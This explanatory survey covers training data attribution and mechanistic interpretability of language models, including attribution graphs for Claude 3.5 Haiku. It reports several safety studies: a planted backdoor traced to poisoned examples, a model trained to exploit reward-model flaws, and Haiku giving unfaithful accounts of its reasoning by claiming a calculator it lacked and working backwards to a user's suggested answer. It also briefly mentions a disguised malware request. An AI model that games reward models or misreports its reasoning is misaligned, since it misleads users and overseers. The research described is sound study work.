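Researchers can test an attribution method directly by retraining the model on many random subsets of the training data. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the examples in it to predict the retrained model's output, then compare the prediction with the actual output. The usual measure, the linear datamodeling score, is how closely the ranking of subsets by predicted output matches their ranking by actual output.

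In the three-number example, the formula gets a perfect score on this test. Removing 9, 4 or 2 leaves means of 3, 5.5 and 6.5, and the formula predicts 3.67, 5.33 and 6. Each predicted change in the mean is a third too small, but the order is right. A high score therefore means that a method ranks examples well by their effect, not that it gets the size of any effect right.

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining for a more targeted test. They chose something a model could learn, removed the sentences that should teach it, and trained one model on all the data and another on what was left. If only the first model learned it, the removed sentences were presumably responsible, and a good attribution method should find them. They used the GPT-2 architecture and trained the models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens.

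One of the grammatical targets was the rule that words such as "anymore" normally need a negation, as in "I'm not playing anymore". A model trained on 5.6 billion tokens preferred the correct sentence 86% of the time. The model trained without the relevant sentences did so 54% of the time, close to chance, so the filter had removed nearly everything that taught the rule.

Facts were much harder to remove. On Wikipedia, the full model correctly answered questions on about 660 of the 3,221 facts that had enough support in the text, such as which city is the capital of Poland. The researchers removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, or either half if the names were less common. The retrained model got 261 of the 660 facts wrong but still got about 400 right. Some sentences probably escaped the filter because they used unusual names. The test was also multiple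 choice, so the model could have picked the right answer because it was generally more common or because of related facts.

The researchers then applied the attribution methods to the 261 facts that had disappeared. At best, 26% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. With K-FAC, 66% mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. Many were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." These ranked highly partly because the researchers had scaled every gradient to the same length, which favors short texts.

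Results for grammar ranged from 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives like "himself". Many of the other sentences on the list were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself".

These results suggest that the puzzle about facts arises partly because the estimates are noisy and partly because a model is also influenced by sentences that never state the fact. A sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer, so finding it on the list is not necessarily an error. The evidence is limited because the models were small, Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single seed, and the full and filtered models saw their data in independent orders. The filtered model may have lost some of the 261 facts because of the order rather than the filter, especially since it also gained facts that the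 full model had got wrong.

### Evidence lost in the average

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used invented facts so that they would know which training documents each fact came from. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on, for example, documents about made-up functions that always return the same value. They then asked the model for that value in a new wording and checked whether attribution methods could find the documents it had learned the value from.

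TRAK, a popular tracing method, found about 90% of the relevant documents when one document taught each fact, but less than 10% when 50 did. Another method, EK-FAC, dropped from 70% to 45%. Adding documents that copied the wording of the question but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's success rate almost to zero.

Yu and colleagues looked at the scores of individual tokens to find out why. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and the methods averaged them with everything else. The usual loss made this worse. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a token. The gradients of the loss and of another measure, the negative log-odds, are related by

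∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−ln[p/(1 − p)])

The better a model has learned a fact, the harder it is to use gradients to find where the fact came from. A token's gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. When the model has learned a fact well, it might give the token that states it a probability of 0.99, so the factor is 0.01 and the gradient almost vanishes. For an unpredictable filler word with a probability of 0.2, the factor is 0.8.

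Using the log-odds removes this factor. In one test of gradient similarity, the usual method found 1% of the right documents. Counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share to 30%, using the log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%.

An invented fact is an easy case, because the model can only have learned it from the documents in the test. Yu and colleagues therefore also used an existing collection of real facts, deleting the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. With the largest deletion, accuracy fell by 40% for TRAK when they used the log-odds, up from 8%, and by 46% for EK-FAC with both changes, up from 30%. This test gives better evidence than checking whether a method finds the expected documents, because it measures the effect of deleting the documents the method ranks highest.

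How well tracing works depends on which part of the output is traced, as well as on the method. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model with 8 billion weights, so that in certain contexts a trigger made it give a particular wrong answer. They then looked for the poisoned training examples with TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training. They graded its ranking of the examples on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.1. TracIn scored 0.48 when they used the loss on the whole response and 0.87 when they used the loss on the answer token alone. Retraining without the top 10% of examples in the answer-token ranking cut the backdoor's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

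For Tolworth, an investigator would do better to trace "14 March 1871" than the whole sentence, because the model could have learned most of the sentence from any biography. Investigators can also choose among attribution methods, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports their claim and ignore the others. That could matter in a dispute over whether a company owes a writer money.

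### Text that resembles an output and text that caused it

It is much easier to search the training data for text that looks like an output. A program can look for the same words in the same order, or for passages with a similar meaning. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls attribution "corroborative" when it finds sources that support an output, and "contributive" when it finds the data that shaped the model's behavior.

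Companies sometimes confuse finding training passages that resemble an output with finding the ones that caused it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a model that its makers say can trace any output to its training data. The feature searches an index of about 11 billion passages, each represented by a list of numbers from a separate, smaller model, and retrieves those whose numbers are close to the query's. When the researchers searched for passages taken from the index, 96.8% appeared in the top ten results. This shows that the search works, but the test didn't measure whether the passages caused any output. A search based on the text alone would return the same passages if a different model had written the output.

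Suppose a search of the training data for "14 March 1871" finds a page about a sculptor born on that day. The page may have made the model more likely to output that date, or the model may have produced the date from general patterns and happened to match the page. Only retraining without the page, or a good estimate of the result, could distinguish these explanations. If the search also finds a page giving Tolworth's real birth date, that page closely resembles the output but probably made the model less likely to produce it.

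Training examples can also cause an output without resembling it. The number sequences that made a student model prefer owls never mention owls, so a search for similar text would not find them. An influence function might, because it compares gradients rather than words.

Resemblance is still useful evidence. In the invented-facts test, a keyword search called BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, beat most of the gradient methods before Yu and colleagues improved them. The documents the model learned a fact from contained the function's unique name. In ordinary text, the document a model learned a fact from often shares words with that fact.

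In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) traced a model's outputs to training passages by training on the outputs themselves. They trained one copy of the model to make a sentence the model had written slightly more likely, and another copy to make it slightly less likely, then looked for the training passages on which the two copies differed most. To compare attribution methods, they trained the model for one more step on each method's top passages and measured how much the sentence's probability changed.

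For a model trained on Wikipedia, Berdoz and colleagues found that the top passage from BM25 changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for their own method. For a model trained on literary books, the top 20 passages from BM25 changed it by 104%, compared with 471% for theirs. The second comparison is less impressive than it looks, since 20 random passages changed the probability by 43%. They also retrained the book model without the top passages, and removing the ones their method chose did the most damage, but they tried this on only four outputs.

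### Reshuffling the data or keeping one run fixed

There is more than one way to do a retraining test. Biderman and colleagues point out that some methods consider hypothetical runs in which the data is reshuffled and the model is trained again, while others keep the real run fixed and estimate how much each example influenced that particular model. The results differ because examples seen later in training have more influence, and researchers often confuse the two approaches.

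One of the two examples from earlier, A, moves a weight halfway towards 1, and the other, B, moves it halfway towards −1. In the real run, A comes first and the weight goes from 0 to −0.25. Without A, it would have ended at −0.5, so A contributed +0.25. Without B, it would have ended at 0.5, so B contributed −0.75. In the opposite order, the contributions would be +0.75 for A and −0.25 for B.

| | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
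|---|---|---|
| Real run, A then B | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Opposite order | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average over both orders | +0.50 | −0.50 |

B mattered three times as much as A in the real run, but they matter equally when averaged over reshuffled runs. The average is useful for deciding whether to buy a dataset for future models. Explaining why an existing chatbot gave a particular answer requires the result from the real run, because that chatbot was trained in a single run with the examples in one order.

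Most of the retraining evidence is about the average across training runs, or something close to it, because a test on random subsets compares many separate runs. Changing the random seed can alter what a model learns, and it can also change which examples seem to matter. Some methods follow the actual training run step by step, but Sindlinger and colleagues left them out of their comparison because they are hard to scale to many queries.

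### Tracing an attention head to its data

Influence functions can also trace a part of the network back to the training examples that shaped it. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads, the components that let a model write "Tolworth" after the second "Agnes" in a prompt that already contains "Agnes Tolworth". They replaced the loss on an output with a score for how well the head performs this task, and calculated the gradients and the Hessian only for the head's own weights.

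The researchers scored every sample from the period of training in which the heads form, using four small Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. They then repeated that period with the original order and seeds to test one real run. Leaving out the highest-scoring samples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing either with the same number of random samples had little effect.

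The samples that most affected the induction heads were highly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX, database rows, and strings of nonsense such as "AczgAczgAczg". Training on repetitive text constantly reinforces what an induction head does, though a person cleaning the data might well have thrown these samples out as junk. Samples that affected one induction head generally affected the others too.

Chen and colleagues then had a language model describe the patterns in these samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding the generated text raised the induction score by 10% to 16% in the four models. The largest model's score rose more with text based on the smallest model's samples than with text based on its own.

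When Chen and colleagues strengthened or weakened the heads by changing the training data, the models also became better or worse at using earlier text to predict later text. This is independent evidence for the link that Olsson and colleagues had found, although repetitive text could have improved the heads and this ability separately. Chen and colleagues also applied their method to models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, but they only inspected the lists because retraining these models would have taken too much compute.

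This comes closer than most attribution to explaining an output fully. For "Tolworth" after the second "Agnes", one can name the component that raised the word's score and the kind of text that helped build it, but not a specific source. Particular samples affected how soon the heads formed but hardly affected whether they formed at all. When the researchers ignored the most influential samples, the heads still formed, but later, and all the models ended up with similar scores. The heads also kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples in the period.

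### When the influence is spread over millions of documents

In the Pythia experiments, the top 10% of samples had up to half of the total positive influence. In a corpus of 10 million samples, that half would be spread across a million samples, so a list of the top ten would leave out nearly all of the influence.

Deleting the training documents that attribution links to an output can have little effect on that output. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to find the documents that made a small Pythia model produce toxic text. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general ability. The document scores had mixed together toxic passages, odd tokens in harmless text, and ordinary function words that the documents happened to share with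 toxic prompts. When the researchers scored tokens instead of documents, they found the cause, and penalizing the worst clusters during training reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

Scores for individual documents can also be misleading when many documents contain the same fact. If 1,000 documents include the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, removing any one of them barely changes the model's answer, so each gets a score near zero. Removing all 1,000 might change the answer to Sydney. Someone reading the scores one at a time would conclude that the model learned this fact from none of them.

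The scores always add up to zero at a true minimum, where the pushes from all the examples cancel out, so they aren't shares of responsibility that add up to 100%. In the three-number example, the influences of 9, 2 and 4 on the output 6 are 1.33, −1 and −0.33. Saying "this book contributed 2% of the answer" would need a further rule for dividing the credit, which the influence function doesn't supply.

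A list of influential documents explains the most when a behavior comes from only a few documents, as with the backdoor. When the influence is spread across many documents, the list can still suggest what sort of text matters, as with repetitive text and induction heads. Matlin and colleagues stress that such a pattern is only a hypothesis, because documents that share words, a source or a way of organizing an argument can all produce the same scores. To test it, researchers have to change that sort of text in the training data and retrain the model.

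For Tolworth's birth date, the highest-scoring documents might well be biographies of other Victorian painters, which would help explain why the model gave a date in the nineteenth century. The same biographies would probably also score highest for 15 March 1871. To explain why the model chose one day over the other, an investigator would have to subtract one set of scores from the other, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with their pairs of correct and incorrect sentences. If the model assigned both dates the same probability, the differences might be tiny for every document, or large ones might cancel out, and only the random draw would determine which date the model gave.

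## Following the computation inside the trained model

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study how a trained model computes an output, such as "14 March 1871" when a user asks a chatbot for Agnes Tolworth's birth date. A list of the training text behind that answer does not show this computation. The researchers keep the trained weights fixed, give the model one prompt, and follow the calculation from the prompt to the output. The hard part is describing billions of multiplications in terms people can understand.

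Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model had chosen "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it. They broke the model's activity into features, used those features to build a more readable replacement model, and graphed how the features affect one another. They then changed features in the original model to check the graph.

### Features instead of neurons

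Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less natural units of study than they first appear. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) connect these mixed responses to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving the concepts overlapping patterns of activity.

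In an invented example, a network has only two neurons but represents three concepts:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Painting | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes for all three, so no single label fits it. Someone who knows the patterns can still read the network. For each pattern, they multiply each neuron's activity by its value in the pattern, add the two products, and set negative sums to zero. If the activity is (1, 0), the sums are 1 for Texas and −0.5 for each of the others, so only Texas is left.

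If Texas and painting are both present, the activity is the sum of their patterns, (0.5, 0.87). The same procedure gives 0.5 for Texas, 0.5 for painting and zero for rain, so it identifies the right concepts but at half the correct strength. The method therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

In a real model, no one knows the patterns in advance. Researchers find them by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder, which must reproduce the model's internal activity using a long list of units. Its loss has two parts:

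loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the units

The first part rewards accuracy, the second pushes most units to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers call the resulting units features, and many respond to something recognizable, such as Texas.

Anthropic used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. A language model alternates attention with blocks of neurons that process each token separately. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the transcoder learns to predict the outputs of these blocks from their inputs, so its features describe steps in the calculation as well as stored information. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token.

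The researchers label a feature by reading the passages in which it is most active, and these labels can be wrong. For arithmetic, they could check the labels by measuring each feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Ameisen and colleagues found many mistakes in the labels they had based on passages alone. For example, a feature they thought represented sums ending in 5 actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They suspect that their labels are worse for less tidy subjects, such as refusing requests.

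### A replacement model and its graph

The researchers then build the replacement model by replacing the blocks of neurons with the features and leaving attention unchanged. The replacement is far from perfect. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best version's top prediction for the next token matched the original's only 50% of the time, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. For Haiku, the features reproduced the blocks' outputs with a normalized error of 21.7%.

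To study a single prompt, the researchers add back everything the features missed as "error nodes", which no one can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original. These corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate:

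effect = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

Suppose the "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A feature that promotes capital cities in general has an activity of 1 and a connection of 1 to the "Austin" feature. The "Austin" feature then receives 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. Three-quarters of that comes from the "Texas" feature.

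An attribution graph shows all of these effects for one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behavior the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

Haiku correctly continues "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use both methods at once.

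The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, Haiku named the capitals of other states. When they swapped the "Texas" features for "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

The same approach can find a step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Haiku which other symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active and promoted the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

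Interventions like these are good evidence that a feature matters, but they are a coarse test of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features at once and used whichever layer gave the largest effect. In a broader test, one feature's influence on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real effect of switching the first feature off. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change, but errors built up over later layers.

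### Known names and invented facts

Lindsey and colleagues also used the method to study why Haiku sometimes invents facts. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the usual chat format, it continued with "Pickleball". Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model had guessed a plausible sport. When they asked the same thing in the chat format, it apologized and said it could find no record of him.

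Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I", so the researchers made a graph for that word. The word "sport" activated features that promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. The "can't answer" features received input from features that are active in any chat, which suggests that the model declines to answer by default. "Unfamiliar name" features also promoted refusal, and they too seem to be active for any name unless something suppresses them.

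The name "Michael Jordan" activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" features. The model then outputs "Basketball".

The researchers tested this explanation by switching on the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin. Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features during the question about Jordan, Haiku sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But switching on the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal variation, which suggests they had found only part of the mechanism.

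The researchers then looked at a mistake the model made on its own. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, one of the researchers, it said it could not confidently name a paper.

Karpathy's name activated several of the same "known" features as Jordan's, though more weakly. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer about Karpathy too. The features apparently detect whether a name is familiar, and the model can recognize Karpathy without being able to name one of his papers.

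Invented numbers show how weak recognition could be enough. Suppose the push towards giving an answer is 3 for every name, and the model declines if the remaining push to decline is greater than that:

| Name | Default push to decline | Suppression by "known" features | Remaining push to decline | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 5 | 0 | 5 | Declines |
| Michael Jordan | 5 | 5 | 0 | Correct answer |
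| Andrej Karpathy | 5 | 3 | 2 | Invented answer |

A chatbot with this circuit should usually have declined to give Agnes Tolworth's birth date, because her name would be unfamiliar. Perhaps its default of declining was weak, or the system prompt or the words "Victorian painter" weakened it. An attribution graph for the first word of the reply might show which. The circuit would not explain why the date was 14 March 1871, because it affects only whether the model answers.

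### The same kind of features in Gemma

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Then they looked for features that were active almost only for one group. One feature was active for "Yellow Submarine" and "12 Angry Men", and another for "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men".

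Changing these features could change whether the model answered. The researchers asked the smaller Gemma chat model for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, and it replied that it lacked the information. When they turned up the "known" feature, it replied that he was a baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it decline to say where LeBron James was born.

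The features differed in power, though the two examples make them look equal. In a test on unknown people and things, turning up the "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline almost every time, while turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Haiku showed something like the opposite. Its "known" features could make it invent an answer about Batkin, but its "unfamiliar name" features could not make it refuse to answer about Jordan. The two models may work differently, or the two methods may have picked out different parts of similar circuits.

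Ferrando and colleagues also found a possible way the features affect what the model recalls. Certain attention heads move facts from the position of a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning up the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names.

### Wrong answers that look like right ones inside

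If a model has internal signals for unfamiliar names, monitoring those signals might help developers detect invented answers. Ferrando and colleagues tried something similar in an older Gemma chat model, using a feature that responds to phrases such as "for reasons unknown". The feature's activity before the answer separated wrong answers from right ones with a score of 73.2, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

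Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, argue that this approach has a basic limit. They distinguish two kinds of wrong answer, associated and unassociated hallucinations. If a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, the hallucination is associated, because the model has probably used the real association between Obama and a city he lived in. Tokyo would be an unassociated hallucination, because it has little to do with him.

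The study tested Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion weights on 12,293 factual questions. In Llama, unassociated wrong answers were easy to tell apart from correct ones. The name produced weaker activity in the early layers, less information moved from the name to the end of the prompt, and the model spread its probability over many possible answers. Associated wrong answers looked like correct ones on all of these measures. They also overlapped substantially with correct answers in a two-dimensional map of the model's activity just before the answer.

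Cheang and colleagues defined the associated answers as those that rely on what the model has stored about the subject, so their finding that these answers draw on that information is not surprising. The overlap with correct answers is more informative, because the two groups could still have differed in some other way.

The paper's title is broader than its results, which show that several kinds of internal activity don't separate associated wrong answers from right ones in two fairly small models. A different measurement might separate them, and a larger model might contain a clearer signal. About 84% of Llama's wrong answers were unassociated, and monitoring could often catch those, though the share depends on the questions. Associated errors made up 1% of answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of answers about popular ones.

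These findings fit the two cases in Haiku fairly well. "Pickleball" for Michael Batkin is an unassociated guess, while the paper Haiku attributed to Karpathy is an associated one because it concerns his field. A familiarity signal would detect the first but not the second. Tolworth's date would probably be detectable too, because the model spread its probability evenly over 300 dates.

### How often models invent facts, and why one did

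Without looking inside a base model, researchers can use Kalai and colleagues' bound to estimate how often it will invent facts, but not to identify which questions it will get wrong.

The known-name circuit helps explain why Haiku invented a paper for Karpathy and not for Batson, although the model apparently lacked the answer in both cases. But a graph for one prompt doesn't show how often the model makes such mistakes, and Lindsey and colleagues studied only one model.

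The two explanations are therefore compatible. The statistics explain why a model trained to predict text would complete "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with a guess. The circuit shows how a post-trained model usually holds back such guesses, and how that can fail. A developer can find out whether a new model invents fewer facts by measuring its error rate on many questions, but would need to look inside the model to find out why it answered one of them falsely.

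### What the graphs leave out

This method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of prompts, partly because its graphs take attention patterns as given. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continued with "Sally". The graph showed that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to that part. Research on induction heads had already explained that in small models, so for this prompt the newer method explains less than the older one.

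The same gap can hide the most important step. On a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it chose B because a feature marked B as the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

Error nodes can also hide nearly all of a computation. In one test, the researchers disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling its capitalization. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to the words that caused it.

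The graphs also show only active features by default, but the known-name circuit depends on inactive ones. Haiku answers about Michael Jordan because the "can't answer" features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan and Batkin, so they needed some idea of what to look for. A researcher with only the Karpathy question might not have known which of the millions of inactive features mattered.

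Features can also be narrower than the ideas people want to use in an explanation. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. The label "say 'during'" would have to cover a group of features, and a person would have to choose which ones.

### Several circuits for one answer

More than one circuit may reproduce the same output. Suppose that in the Dallas example, the route through "Texas" adds 3 to the score for "Austin", the direct route from "Dallas" also adds 3, and the next best answer, "Houston", has a score of 2. The model then still answers "Austin" when only one of the routes is kept. A researcher who keeps the route through "Texas" may conclude that the model reasons in two steps, while a colleague who keeps the direct route may conclude that it has memorized an association. They would have to remove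 both routes to see that either one is enough.

The result also depends on how researchers remove a part. Cirillo and colleagues describe several options, including setting its activity to zero or to its average over many prompts. If a part adds 5 to the score for "Austin" on this prompt and 4 on an average prompt, setting it to zero lowers the score by 5, its whole contribution. Setting it to its average lowers the score by only 1, the extra amount it contributes on this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues cite research by Miller and colleagues, which found that tests of circuits are highly sensitive to such choices, even when the changes seem insignificant.

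Two kinds of replacement model can also produce different graphs for the same prompt. With "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder that treats each layer separately produces a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version merges them into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also shows "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph omits. If the real model does the same, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how it works.

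Rival descriptions are hard to rule out even in tiny networks, as the dispute over the "clock" and "pizza" methods of addition shows. Researchers can narrow the choice by testing cases where the rival descriptions predict different results. In the Dallas example, if the model used only the direct route, we would not expect "California" features to produce "Sacramento". They did, which shows that the two-step route works, but not how much it contributed to the original answer.

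Newer reviews describe many of the same problems. According to Cirillo and colleagues, a sparse autoencoder may lack the concept a researcher is looking for, and mechanistic methods perform poorly on data unlike the data used to develop them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list failures of sparse autoencoders, including features that change with the random seed. Two researchers studying the same model might therefore start from different features. The review also says it is unclear whether current methods are enough to deal with the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

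Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes free software that outsiders can use to repeat this kind of analysis on models with published weights. They cannot use it on Claude, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private.

### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much easier than tracing its computation, but its reply may not describe what happened. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated that the sum was near 92, another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9, and together they produced the correct answer, 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers think Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

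Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is sometimes more reliable. When Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it actually computing the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8.

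The researchers confirmed this by changing the user's suggestion. The cosine reasoning always ended at the suggested answer, while the square-root reasoning ended at the right one. Anyone can run this test because it only requires changing the prompt. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to check. Even a made-up step can influence the answer that follows.

### Where a circuit came from

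A circuit can show how a model used its weights on one occasion, but not why training produced those weights. For known names, there are some clues about training. Ferrando and colleagues found their features with autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma, which had not yet learned to decline questions. The same features affected refusals in the chat version, so post-training probably connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already created.

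Such a signal would help a base model predict text. After a familiar name, the model can recall facts about the person, while after an unfamiliar one it has to rely on what is usual for such people. This may be why the features formed, but studying the finished circuit can't confirm it.

Knowing how a model was trained helps most when researchers controlled the training. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that another team had trained on invented documents about flaws in the systems that score AI answers. According to the documents, these systems gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. That other team then trained the model directly to exploit some of these flaws, including the one about chocolate but not the one about poems.

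The model answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. The graph showed that the main cause was a direct tendency to mention chocolate whenever the subject was food. Features representing the scoring flaws in general had a weaker effect, but suppressing them was enough to change the answer to "vegetables". The same features helped produce the extra verses in poems. In one example, suppressing them cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

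The training record explains why this model would put chocolate in soup, but it doesn't show that the model learned two ways of doing so. The graph shows both, but the researchers could recognize the second only because they knew about the invented documents. Someone would still have to find the training examples that produced the known-name features, as Chen and colleagues did for induction heads in small models. Outsiders could try this with Olmo 3, whose developers published its training data, but only Anthropic could do it for Claude.
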